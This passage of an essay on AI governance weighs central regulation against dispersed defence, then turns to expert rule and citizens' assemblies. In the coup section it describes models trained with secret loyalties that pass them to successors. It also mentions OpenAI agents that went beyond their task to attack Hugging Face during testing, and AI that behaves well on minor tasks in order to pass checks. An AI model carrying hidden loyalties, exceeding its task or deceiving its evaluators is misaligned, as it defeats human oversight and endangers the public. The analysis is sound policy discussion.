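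Other industries might want to use an AI regulator too. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that technology companies have seldom lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. But schools, hospitals, banks, lawyers and media companies all have something to lose from AI, and any of them could ask a central regulator for protection. The regulator might then block useful products in the name of safety.

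The best reply is that capture is mainly a reason to design regulators carefully. If capture is likely to produce weak rules, a captured regulator leaves the public roughly where it would be with no regulator, though at greater expense and perhaps with a false sense of security. Stigler thought preaching to officials was pointless. He wrote that a different kind of commission would need different political support and would have to reward its members for something other than serving the industry. Wei and colleagues recommend independent funding, more technical expertise in government, and stricter transparency and ethics rules. The industry will lobby over those reforms too, so they will probably reduce capture without ending it.

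### Control over AI as a route to power

Capture usually means that companies get more profit or fewer rules. A worse possibility is that someone uses control over AI to take over the state. People who attempt a coup have always needed help, because somebody has to carry the guns and keep the electricity on. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to depose Mikhail Gorbachev, but their coup collapsed within three days, partly because soldiers would not attack the Russian parliament. AI could remove this protection by doing the work of people who might refuse to help.

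In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which this could happen, and a plotter might combine them:

- **Open loyalty to a leader.** A head of state or company chief replaces soldiers, officials or staff with AI systems that obey the leader personally. Nobody remains in a position to refuse an illegal order.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone inside a developer trains a model to behave normally while serving that person's interests. Governments and armies then adopt it. If the model helps to build its successors, it may pass the loyalty on to them.
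- **Exclusive access.** A few people control systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. They can run a great many copies at once, and their opponents have nothing comparable.

A central authority could make all three easier. If one public project built all the most capable systems, its head would have exclusive access by design, and a single corrupted model could reach every part of the government. But a company could also attempt a coup in a country with no AI regulator, and outside auditors might find secret loyalties. Davidson and colleagues therefore want some central rules, including audits for secret loyalties and limits on what leaders may ask AI to do. They also want several groups to have access to powerful systems.

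Buying AI from several suppliers makes an army safer only if no single supplier's systems could seize power against the others. Suppose each supplier has a 2 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty, independently of the others. With one supplier, the army has a 2 per cent chance of a serious problem. With three, the chance that at least one is disloyal rises to about 6 per cent (1 − 0.98^3), while the chance that all three are falls to less than one in 100,000 (0.02^3).

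A human coup may also make an AI takeover easier. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* on LessWrong, one reader argued that plotters would have to trust their AI and could not easily use people to keep it under control. If the AI had its own aims, the plotters would have given it an excellent opportunity to pursue them. That seems right, so people who fear rogue AI also have reason to fear concentrated human power.

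Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had warned earlier that safety rules could themselves concentrate power. In July 2023, his *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) criticised a proposal by researchers, many of them with ties to AI companies, for safety standards and possibly licences for frontier models. Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will do no harm, just as nobody could guarantee it of a computer or a pen. To prevent misuse, he reasons, a regulator must therefore keep the model itself from the public and allow only a restricted service. People inside the company could still study, retrain and use the full version without restrictions. If AI becomes extremely powerful, they would too, and the board that grants the licences might become even more powerful than they are.

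He also thinks people would get around the restrictions. The weights are just numbers, so a thief, a blackmailer or a bribed employee can copy them. Criminals and hostile states would then have the full model, while law-abiding people would not. To stop anyone from training a new model, governments would eventually have to monitor personal computers, because gamers' graphics chips can train models too.

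Howard would rather regulate risky uses and make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, since a model does nothing until somebody uses it. The attack on Hugging Face makes the distinction between development and use look less reassuring, because OpenAI's agents went beyond their task while the company was still evaluating them. Testing is a kind of use, so he could say the attack fits his principle, but then rules on use must also cover testing in the developer's own laboratory.

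He also wrote that "we have time", citing a forecast of less than a 1 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2043. That forecast now looks badly overconfident.

Howard's warning about power holds up better than his timing. But high costs can also concentrate the best systems among a few companies, even without licensing. In 2023 Howard thought any large company could train a leading model for about $100 million, and within a year one of Wei and colleagues' experts was talking about runs that cost ten times as much. Nielsen also argued that an openly available model gives power to people who want to cause a pandemic. A defender of licensing can therefore accept much of Howard's concern and ask for rules on what the few companies may do with the full model, as well as on what they may release.

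*Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (Ngo, 2024) calls the AI safety community, which asks for such rules, "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to act in ways that greatly increase its power. The community raises large sums of money, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to shape the values of AI systems, and favours keeping research and model weights private. Richard Ngo, who then worked at OpenAI, does not accuse anyone of selfishness, and says that people need some power to achieve anything. But outsiders cannot easily tell sincere reformers from people who want power for themselves when both do the same things, so they judge a policy by who gains power from it.

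Ngo expects the problem to get worse as AI becomes more valuable, because people who are very good at winning power struggles will join in. Safety campaigners could build a strong institution and then lose control of it to someone far more ruthless. He recommends that campaigners put more effort into informing the public and into mechanisms that prevent concentration of power. He also wants them to care more about whether officials are competent and less about whether they already worry about AI. He thinks people who see it as their job to "ensure" that AI goes well will be drawn into controlling everyone who might spoil the plan.

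Companies such as Ngo's own employer also seek a lot of power, as he acknowledges, and a weaker safety movement would leave them with less opposition. In a later review on the same forum, another writer objected that AI would have become a partisan issue in the United States whatever safety campaigners did, so Ngo's advice could not have helped much. Ngo's observation is mainly useful as a warning to reformers that good motives will not make others trust them, and that they should ask only for powers they would accept in their opponents' hands. It is little help in judging whether any particular safety rule is a good one.

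### When nobody is left outside

Many bad governments have fallen to revolts, lost wars, or fallen behind freer and richer neighbours. A world government would have no neighbours, and if it also had loyal AI systems that never grew old or changed sides, it might outlast any tyranny so far. This is the main worry about the global policing that Bostrom proposes to protect against the inventions he calls black balls.

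The economist Robin Hanson replied to Bostrom in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2018 post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He is milder than many people who share his doubts. Bostrom passed over the drawbacks of strong governance as already familiar, but Hanson answers that scholars who look for new benefits of governance in future conditions should also look for new dangers. He fears that policy based on extreme, unlikely scenarios will go wrong, because other extreme scenarios support less governance and nobody knows how to weigh the two. He concludes that people should get better at governing so that they can have the benefits without the drawbacks, and many supporters of wise institutions would agree.

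Hanson also doubts that small groups are becoming more dangerous, and had seen no data showing that they were. He quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who compared weapons by how many people they could kill per dollar and found AK-47 rifles and nuclear weapons about equal. This comparison is useful evidence against a gradual rise in danger before 2018, but much weaker evidence against a black ball, which would by its nature break from the earlier trend.

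Maxwell Tabarrok goes further and argues that Bostrom's remedy would probably increase the risk of catastrophe. To protect humanity for centuries, a global surveillance state would first have to stay in power, so it would have reasons to crush dissent, find scapegoats and block any invention that might strengthen its opponents. Tabarrok thinks at least 15 per cent of people would strongly resist it. Bostrom counts the death of 15 per cent of the population as devastation, so a government that killed all its opponents could itself cause devastation by that definition. This is close to the worst case, because most dictatorships imprison or frighten far more people than they kill, but governments have murdered and starved millions of their own citizens.

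Tabarrok adds that such a state would want black balls for itself. It would need AI to watch everyone, and Bostrom suggests that it might keep nuclear weapons to deter rebels. It also might not use its power well. Many governments that could tax pollution subsidise fossil fuels instead, because the groups that benefit are better organised than the public. Stigler's argument would apply to a global state too, and there would be no other country to compare it with.

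His answer to dangerous inventions is to make progress faster and broader, so that antidotes arrive sooner. The benefit depends on the order in which inventions appear. Suppose a hundred inventions remain, one of them deadly and another its antidote. If people discover them one at a time in random order, the deadly one comes first half the time. If they discover them ten at a time, the two arrive together in about 9 per cent of cases, and the deadly one still comes first in about 45 per cent. Broader progress therefore helps only slightly in this simple model. Faster progress helps more, if civilisation survives long enough to use the antidote.

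Bostrom's defenders can reply that Tabarrok attacks the most extreme version of the proposal. Tabarrok accepts that modest international policing of nuclear weapons has done some good and that similar measures could reduce other risks. The disagreement is then about how much power an authority needs and how likely that much power is to go wrong.

The two sides would also have to agree on how bad lasting tyranny is. Tyranny and disaster were treated as equally bad in the rough calculation about Bostrom's hypothesis. Suppose the risk of technological disaster over some period is 10 per cent, and an authority would reduce it to 4 per cent but add an 8 per cent risk of lasting tyranny. If the harm of a disaster is 1 and the harm of tyranny is *t*, the expected harm is 0.10 without the authority and 0.04 + 0.08*t* with it. The second figure is larger when *t* is greater than 0.75, so people should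 reject the authority if they think tyranny is more than three-quarters as bad as the disaster.

The break-even value is the reduction in the risk of disaster divided by the added risk of tyranny, so it depends heavily on the quality of the authority. The figures below are invented, like those above.

| Type of authority | Risk of disaster falls from 10% to | Added risk of tyranny | Bad bargain if tyranny is worse than |
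|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 4% | 8% | 0.75 times the disaster |
| Under industry influence | 8% | 8% | 0.25 times the disaster |
| Less effective, but with strong checks | 5% | 2% | 2.5 times the disaster |

How bad tyranny is by comparison depends on the disaster, and people who argue about strong governance often have different disasters in mind. If the disaster is human extinction, *t* can exceed 0.75 only if tyranny destroys more than three-quarters of what makes the future worth having and lasts more or less permanently. Some tyrannies might be that bad, but a cruel century followed by recovery would fall far below that threshold. If the disaster is a deep ten-year slump, which also meets Bostrom's definition of devastation, then a tyranny lasting centuries would be far worse than the slump it was supposed to prevent.

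Given these numbers, much better protection against tyranny is well worth a little less protection against disaster. Courts, voters, a free press and rival parties can protect a single country from tyranny, though they sometimes fail. To provide similar protection, a world authority with a monopoly of force would have to leave other people with enough power to stop it, but those people might then also be able to stop it from preventing a disaster.

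## Relying on many defenders and ordinary law instead

Many people who distrust central control of AI would rather make society harder to damage, so that less depends on who holds the most powerful models. They would rely on ordinary law, many separate defenders, and several regulators instead of one.

### AI as a normal technology

In April 2025, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave this view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to matter about as much as the industrial revolution, but they expect its effects to take decades because people must first build products, reorganise their work and satisfy regulators. Many readers took "normal" to mean mundane, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) corrected this misreading in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*.

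Slow adoption doesn't protect against criminals, who don't need anyone's approval to use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the best defences against misuse lie outside the model. Suppose someone asks a model for a persuasive email. The request doesn't show whether the person will use the email for a sales campaign or a fraud, and refusing all such requests would turn away honest customers. Email filters, browser warnings and staff training work whether a person or a model wrote the message, and people have been improving them for decades.

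Narayanan and Kapoor also regard reckless competition as an old problem with known remedies. Meatpackers, steamboat operators and mining companies all cut corners on safety until the law made them bear the cost. With self-driving cars, several federal, state and local regulators shared the oversight. Cruise, which was more aggressive than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. These few companies are a small sample, and Narayanan and Kapoor also cite a less successful case, social media, where regulators have been slow to act and social harms are hard to trace to one company's recommendation algorithm. Ordinary law seems to work best where a victim can point to the product that caused the injury.

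They mainly recommend resilience, a system's capacity to deal with harm. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which limits who can obtain powerful AI.

| | Nonproliferation | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Keep powerful AI in few hands | Limit the damage, whoever has it |
| Typical measures | Licences, export controls, bans on openly available models | Software repair, screening of orders for genetic material, incident reports, competing regulators |
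| Who must act | A few companies and agencies | Legislatures, agencies, hospitals, schools, software maintainers |
| How it fails | All at once, if someone steals or copies a model | Piece by piece, where defenders are poor or slow |

Restrictions would also leave more of the economy dependent on the same few models, so one flaw could affect everyone, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. The authors also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, and that the belief that AI may destroy humanity is still controversial.

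Narayanan and Kapoor argue that most resilience measures, such as early warning systems and protection for whistleblowers, would be useful whatever AI turns out to be. But they acknowledge that openly available models and competing regulators might make a superintelligent system harder to control, so they would pursue these measures cautiously and be ready to change course.

### What the authors say now

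AI improved quickly in the following year, and the journalist Derek Thompson argued that its dangers now justified extraordinary government action. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on harms nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses normal lawmaking.

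Their best precedent is encryption. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who released some, fearing that criminals would use the software to hide. Courts and later administrations rolled the restrictions back, and encryption now protects online banking. Another precedent is the fuzzer, a program that bombards software with unusual inputs to find flaws. Fuzzers have been "superhuman" at this for years and are free to anyone, yet they became a standard tool of defence. They admit that such transitions do harm, as when 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites in the early years of the internet.

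The reply depends more on powerful models being hard to contain than on AI being slow. The authors write that openly available models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions can delay the spread of powerful models by a few months at most. This makes resilience more urgent but less likely to be in place in time. The authors concede that governments have a poor record of investing in resilience, and that it would require many bodies to cooperate in a country whose federal government is not known for coordinating well.

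In November 2026, the two authors and a colleague started a research group to work on such problems. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the "most neglected" part of the defence against AI risks. The paper keeps the earlier recommendation of resilience but is less optimistic about catastrophic risks than Narayanan was in *AI as Normal Technology*, his slides on the original essay, where he wrote, "We have work to do but we're on track."

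### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reached a similar policy from nearly the opposite premise. He regards AI as a new type of mind that might overtake people and even cause their extinction. In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) nevertheless wants technology to advance, provided that people choose its direction instead of leaving it to profit. He distrusts plans that give "a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Nielsen, 2023, *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*).

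Buterin calls his alternative d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defence, decentralisation, democracy or "differential". He argues that people who can easily defend themselves don't need a powerful protector. His example is Switzerland, where mountains made invasion difficult and free government could thrive. In *去中心化和民主的差异性防御加速(d/acc)在一年后怎么样了?*, a Chinese translation of his essay *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) reports progress on open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and crowd-written corrections to social media posts.

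The "differential" part comes from Bostrom's 2002 policy of differential technological development, which favours technologies that protect people over ones that endanger them. Buterin also asks whether a technology spreads power or concentrates it. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that in 2002 Bostrom recommended both surveillance and superintelligence as ways to reduce other risks. Surveillance might pass Bostrom's test, but it usually concentrates power, which Buterin's test counts against it.

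Nielsen shows that it is often unclear whether a technology is defensive. Ronald Reagan's proposed missile shield would have protected Americans from nuclear attack, but many analysts thought it would also have made an American first strike more likely, because the United States would have had less to fear from retaliation. Even a vaccine can help an aggressor who withholds it from the other side. Nielsen doesn't abandon the idea, but he wants a variety of independent people to keep reassessing which technologies are defensive. This is sensible, though it means that d/acc also needs good judgement from whoever funds the research.

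Decentralised groups find it harder to stop harmful projects than to fund good ones. Buterin found this when he advised a grants programme in which small donors helped decide how to divide a larger fund. After some of the money went to Twitter influencers, he proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, but many participants hated the idea. He observes that even very democratic organisations often leave such decisions to a central board. If so, d/acc is better suited to getting vaccines made than to stopping a reckless laboratory.

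By late 2026 Buterin was worried about laboratories that consider themselves the careful ones. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he criticises a fallback plan that the writer Scott Alexander defends. Under it, the most safety-minded companies would build dangerous AI as fast as they could, use their lead to make it safer, and release it just before less careful rivals caught up. Buterin thinks this is in practice the same as an open bid for dominance. If several companies followed the plan, each could see the others as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company*. Buterin would prefer openly available models, dispersed defences, cryptographic checks and oversight across borders.

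*Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes Alexander's reply that he would much rather have a pause that everyone joined or, failing that, one among the careful companies. The two men therefore disagree mainly about what to do if bargaining fails. Open models would give more people the means to defend themselves, but they would also shorten the lead that Alexander's careful company was supposed to use to work on safety.

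### Sharing out the oversight

Polycentric governance, in which many independent decision-making bodies can check one another, applies the same preference to regulators. If one regulator is captured or mistaken, others may still act. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) offers the most ambitious recent design. It argues that some AI systems are no longer merely tools of existing institutions, since they screen job applicants, decide on loans and influence what people read. It counts these systems as a fourth social actor, alongside the people, the state and enterprises, without claiming that they are conscious or have rights.

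They then trace how five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) move among the four actors. Epistemic power is power over what people know. They borrow federalism and the separation of powers from constitutional law, so that no actor can gather too much power without resistance from the others. The design assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy.

The fourth actor, the AI system itself, seems the weakest part of the scheme. A court can fine a company and voters can remove a government, but neither can do much to an AI system except through the people who run it. Treating the AI as a separate actor might also let a company blame it for the company's own decisions. And if citizens, officials and managers all rely on the same model, they could all miss its mistakes.

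Any polycentric system must also settle what happens when regulators disagree. Adding regulators does not remove the choice between caution and permissiveness. Suppose three independent regulators each have a 70 per cent chance of recognising a dangerous product and a 10 per cent chance of condemning a harmless one. If any one of them can block a product, together they stop about 97 per cent of the dangerous ones (1 − 0.3^3), but also about 27 per cent of the harmless ones (1 − 0.9^3). If two must agree, they block only about 3 per cent of the harmless products, but let more than a fifth of the dangerous ones through.

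### When dispersed defence works

All these proposals depend on defence being cheaper or faster than attack, and on the defenders acting in time. Defenders as a group can often outspend criminals, so defence does not have to be cheaper against each individual attack. But they have to protect every target, while an attacker can pick the weakest.

Software gives defenders some advantages. They can examine their own code before anyone else sees it, and once somebody has written a repair, copying it to a million machines takes almost no effort. Getting the owners of those machines to install it is harder. Suppose that defenders get a powerful flaw-finding model some months before attackers do, and that a well-staffed technology company installs half of its missing repairs every month, while a hospital takes four months to install half. If both lack all the repairs at the start, the share still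 missing when the attackers catch up is 2^(−*H*/*h*), where *H* is the head start and *h* is the time the organisation takes to install half.

| Head start | Technology company | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| 2 months | 25% | 71% |
| 4 months | 6% | 50% |
| 8 months | 0.4% | 25% |

Only the ratio of the two times matters, so halving the time the hospital takes to install repairs helps as much as doubling its head start. That supports Narayanan and Kapoor, who think the head start can never be long. It also shows that a short head start mostly protects organisations that were already well defended.

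### Project Glasswing

This was tried in April 2026, when Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, so good at hacking that it restricted access. Its programme, Project Glasswing, gave the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. *Holy Mythos*, a personal newsletter by jessleao, describes Anthropic engineers with no formal security training who asked the model to look for serious flaws overnight and woke up to complete, working attacks.

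The model found potential bugs much faster than people could deal with them. At the time of the newsletter, people had fully patched less than 1 per cent. That was an early count, and some potential bugs may have been harmless, but it suggests that the bottleneck had moved from finding flaws to repairing them. In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), Epoch AI found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Exploiting flaws is what attackers need most, although defenders can also do it to learn which repairs are urgent.

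Glasswing is an awkward example for both sides of the argument. The defenders worked in many separate places, as supporters of resilience would like, but a single company, Anthropic, chose who they were. A hospital or a school district outside the programme had no say. Dispersed defence seems to have needed one company to control access for a while, because if Anthropic had released the model to everyone, attackers would have had it on the same day, as in the top row of the table.

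Narayanan and Kapoor can accept this without giving up much of their argument. They call Glasswing "important but insufficient", concede that restricting access may help in the short run, and want similar help for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. A gatekeeper for a few months is much less dangerous than a permanent one. But each more capable model will raise the same problem, and a series of temporary gatekeepers could start to look permanent, especially if the same company fills the role each time.

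### Proofs for 123 libraries

Defenders would be better off if the flaws did not exist. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has some property, such as never crashing in a certain way, and a computer can check each step. It used to take far too much work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, October 2026) reported that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases it first had to patch bugs it found. Anthropic did the work with a partner, Theorem.

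This is much closer to the world that Buterin wants. A sound proof removes a whole class of attacks, and it keeps working when attackers get a better model. Once the result is public, it matters less who controls access to the model. Nobody has to trust Claude or Anthropic either, because the checking program will reject a faulty proof wherever it came from.

The proofs cover only the properties that somebody thought to state. One shows that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It does not cover larger inputs or other kinds of error, and no proof about a library will stop an employee from giving away a password. A proof that a program carries out an encryption method correctly is also little help if someone discovers how to break the method. *AI Could Weaken Ethereum Security as Cryptographic Risks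 Grow, Vitalik Buterin Warns* (Ishtiaque, 2026) reports Buterin's fear that AI will discover how to break such methods, which would also damage the cryptographic checks in Buterin's own plan.

### Biological attack

The condition is hardest to meet in biology, because vaccines can't be sent out like software patches. Manufacturers have to make each dose and nurses have to give it, while a virus copies itself. Defences that stop nearly every attacker may also be inadequate when a single success could kill millions, as Bostrom's arithmetic about rare attackers showed.

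Narayanan and Kapoor reply that an attacker needs not only information but also materials, equipment, and practical laboratory skills that are hard to learn from text. Governments could make attacks harder now by requiring better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials, and paying trusted experts to look for gaps. These measures work whether the attacker learned from an AI model, a website or a university. They therefore consider bioterrorism no more an AI risk than an internet risk.

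These measures are good, but they don't show that restricting models is unnecessary. If AI supplies some of the missing skill, more people will get as far as ordering materials, and screening will have to work more often. Screening is also only as strong as the least careful supplier. A buyer whom ninety-nine suppliers refuse can go to the hundredth, so the rule has to bind every supplier in every country. Such a rule is centralized, but it is narrow and gives nobody control over AI. The more serious problem is that governments have neglected such defences for years, as Narayanan and Kapoor themselves complain. Anyone who argues for relying on these defences has to consider the ones that exist now as well as the ones that would be wise to build.

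### Loss of control

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system acts disastrously against its makers' intentions, a "speculative" risk. They mean that we don't yet know whether the true risk is zero and that research could settle the matter, as when astronomers gave an asteroid a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth and later measurements resolved the question. They expect organisations to test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. An organisation would not, for example, give more important work to a robot that stole paperclips when told to fetch some quickly.

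The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against part of this, because OpenAI was still testing its agents and had not yet given them a responsible job. The authors could answer that the damage was small and that stronger defences at the target, which they generally recommend, would have helped. But a system clever enough to behave well in every minor task would pass their filter. The authors regard such deception as an engineering problem and believe that AI will also make it easier to detect.

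*AI is Not Normal Technology* rejects their assumption that people can control AI without technical breakthroughs, but accepts that their policy conclusions may be right. It argues that strong defences matter even more if AI is not normal. That holds for many threats, but if AI is the threat, defenders who rely on AI may have to depend on systems with the same faults as the ones they are defending against.

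*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) later put a clearer limit on the claim, saying that the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as AI that improves itself. METR's November assessment found AI already speeding up research at Anthropic, mostly as measured on tasks with clear answers. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing gap between AI's performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones, and report that expert reviewers firmly rejected research papers written by AI agents. The two findings are compatible. Fast enough improvement on well-defined tasks could be dangerous even if the papers stayed bad, but so far there is no sign that AI can run the whole research process alone.

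Buterin takes loss of control more seriously, and he has not relied on dispersed defence alone to prevent it. In his January 2025 essay he proposed legal liability for the users, deployers and developers of AI, along with a global "soft pause" at the hardware level, according to Coinlive. Someone would need the authority to trigger that pause worldwide, which is hard to reconcile with his distrust of central power. Dobler (2026) reports in *Vitalik Buterin warnt* that by November 2026 Buterin considered a brake on AI hopeless. Liability might still make companies more careful, but a court can award damages only after the harm, and the company may be unable to pay them.

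## Experts, citizens or AI systems as the deciders

Somebody would have to decide when to use Buterin's worldwide pause, or any of the licences, vetoes and speed limits that people have proposed. People have argued since Plato about whether wisdom gives anyone the right to decide for others, even though it seems natural to give such powers to whoever has the best judgement. If wisdom does give that right, AI systems may have it as well as human experts.

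### The case for expert rule

In the *Republic*, written around 375 BC, Plato compares a democracy to a ship whose sailors fight over the helm although none of them has learned navigation. They dismiss the one true navigator as a useless stargazer. Plato would hand the state to philosophers, who would begin to rule at fifty after ten years of mathematics, five of philosophical argument and fifteen in lesser public posts. He would also deny them private property and families of their own, so he evidently didn't expect knowledge alone to keep them honest.

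Technocracy is rule by experts on the ground of their knowledge. In *Against Democracy*, the philosopher Jason Brennan (2016) defends a related system, epistocracy, in which people who know more about politics have more power. He mainly objects to the incentives democracy gives voters. One vote among millions almost never changes the result, so a voter has little to gain from studying policy or to lose from indulging a prejudice, yet the majority's choice binds everyone. Brennan compares the public to a defendant whose jury ignored the evidence. He argues that the defendant would have no duty to accept the verdict, and infers that citizens have a right not to live under high-stakes decisions made incompetently or in bad faith.

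Brennan's remedies include extra votes for people who pass a test, and a council of experts that could veto laws but not make them. He also discusses "government by simulated oracle", in which voters state their preferences and answer questions about basic political facts. Statisticians then estimate what a public with the same demographics would have wanted if everyone had answered correctly. He treats all this as an empirical matter and would keep democracy if it worked better.

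AI seems to support his argument. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) reports that 63 per cent of Americans favour a pause in AI development and data-centre construction, but most of them have probably never read a safety evaluation. Democracies already let central banks set interest rates and specialist agencies approve medicines, and few people consider this tyrannical.

### "What makes you boss?"

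The political scientist Robert Dahl criticised guardianship, his name for Plato's idea that the wisest should rule, in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) and *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989). He accepted that people sensibly leave some decisions to those who know more, as a patient does with a surgeon. But the patient chooses the surgeon, agrees to the operation and can leave, whereas Plato's citizens cannot dismiss their guardians. Dahl thought delegation was acceptable as long as the public kept final control. A central bank meets that condition if the legislature can change its mandate.

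He also doubted that anyone has the knowledge that guardians would need. A ruler has to know both what will probably happen and which outcomes are worth having, and training in the first gives no authority on the second. Generals and physicists knew far more about nuclear weapons than the public did, but whether to aim them at cities was a moral question. AI raises many such questions. Experts cannot yet agree on the size of the risks. Even if they could one day show that a two-year delay would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 3 per cent to 1 per cent and postpone a treatment for Alzheimer's disease by two years, knowing how to train a model wouldn't tell them whether the delay was worth it.

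The philosopher David Estlund grants the experts more than Dahl does. In *Democratic Authority* (2008) he supposes that some people do know better, about ends as well as means, and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Someone who knows a lot about nutrition has no right to choose what the neighbours eat. Estlund thinks that a government, because it uses force, needs a justification that every reasonable person could accept, and reasonable people will not agree on who is wise. Any test of wisdom might also favour a group with a bias that nobody has noticed. In the case of AI, a likely bias is towards the companies that build frontier models, since many of the people who know most about the models work for them.

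Brennan can ask in return what makes 51 per cent of the voters the boss. This seems a fair challenge, because a majority also imposes its decisions on people who think them foolish. Estlund answers that equal votes at least don't require anyone to accept that somebody else is wiser. But he doesn't think equality is enough, because a coin toss would treat everyone equally too. On his view, democracy has authority partly because it tends to decide better than chance. So even this defence of democracy depends on the factual claim that ordinary people together decide reasonably well.

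### The jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet proved that a majority can be much more reliable than its members. His theorem assumes two options, one of them correct, and an odd number *n* of voters, each of whom picks the correct one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is the sum of

C(*n*, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *k*)

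over every *k* from (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*. Here *k* is the number of voters who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* voters out of *n*.

If 101 voters are each right 55 per cent of the time, an average of 55.55 of them will be right, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much the number varies) of about 5. The majority is wrong only when fewer than 51 voters are right, which is at least about one standard deviation below the average. This happens about 16 per cent of the time, so the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time.

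| Number of voters | Majority is right if each voter is right 55% of the time | Majority is right if each voter is right 45% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 11 | 63% | 37% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

The theorem therefore supports the case for democracy only if voters do better than chance. If they do slightly worse, perhaps because a campaign has misled them, a larger vote makes a mistake more likely. The theorem also applies to experts, so it does not favour citizens over them. If nine independent experts are each right 70 per cent of the time, their majority is right about 90 per cent of the time, which is more often than the majority of the 101 citizens.

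Independence is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose all 101 citizens vote as the same AI model advises, and the model is right 80 per cent of the time. Each citizen's accuracy rises from 55 per cent to 80, but the assembly's falls from 84 per cent to 80 because it now makes exactly the model's mistakes. A shared briefing or a single charismatic expert would do the same harm. Real voters are somewhere between fully independent and fully dependent on one source, and it is difficult to measure where.

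### Diversity and its critics

Hélène Landemore (2013), in *Democratic Reason*, rests much of her case on diversity. People who approach a problem in different ways tend to make different mistakes, which partly cancel out. She draws on the social scientist Scott Page, who uses an equation in which the squared error of a group's average guess exactly equals its members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. If three people guess that a new model will take 4, 10 and 19 months to master some task, and the answer is 10, their average guess is 11 and its squared error is 1. Their individual squared errors are 36, 0 and 81, which average 39, and subtracting the variance of the guesses, 38, also gives 1.

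Landemore also uses a result from Hong and Page (2004), *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. In their simulations, computer agents search a ring of numbers for the highest one. Each agent has its own short list of step sizes and moves whenever one of those steps lands on a higher number. When it gets stuck, the next agent continues from there. The best agents have similar lists, so they tend to get stuck in the same places. Groups picked at random did slightly better than groups of the best agents because they more often included an agent with a step that helped. Landemore infers that a large and inclusive assembly will often outthink a small body of very clever people.

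The mathematician Abigail Thompson (2014) objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that the theorem behind these simulations is close to trivial. Its assumptions ensure that whenever the search is stuck short of the best answer, some agent can improve on it, which nothing guarantees in a real assembly. The agents also all agree about which of two numbers is higher, while people in politics disagree about what counts as an improvement. And Page's equation is true of any guesses, however poor. If a fourth person guesses 70 months, the group becomes far more diverse and its average moves from 11 to almost 26.

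These objections leave Landemore with a weaker but still useful claim. Specialists who trained in the same departments and work for the same few companies probably share blind spots, and outsiders may notice some of them. That is a good reason to include ordinary people in a decision about AI, but it does not show that they would decide better alone.

### A global assembly as witness

Dahl suggested in 1989 that about a thousand citizens chosen at random might deliberate on one issue for a year and then announce their choices. A citizens' assembly is a similar body, in which people chosen by lot study a question, deliberate, and give recommendations or decisions. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) applied the idea to AI. In September 2026, Landemore and Tang proposed a global assembly to help set the pace of frontier AI.

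Their assembly would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both frontier companies and national governments. They see the race as a stag hunt, in which each side would cooperate if it trusted the other to do the same, so the assembly's main job would be to provide evaluations that both sides can believe. Beijing has little reason to believe evaluators brought in by an American company, and might find it easier to believe an assembly that neither side had picked. The assembly would not need an army or police to do this job, and they argue that no "global regulatory leviathan" is necessary.

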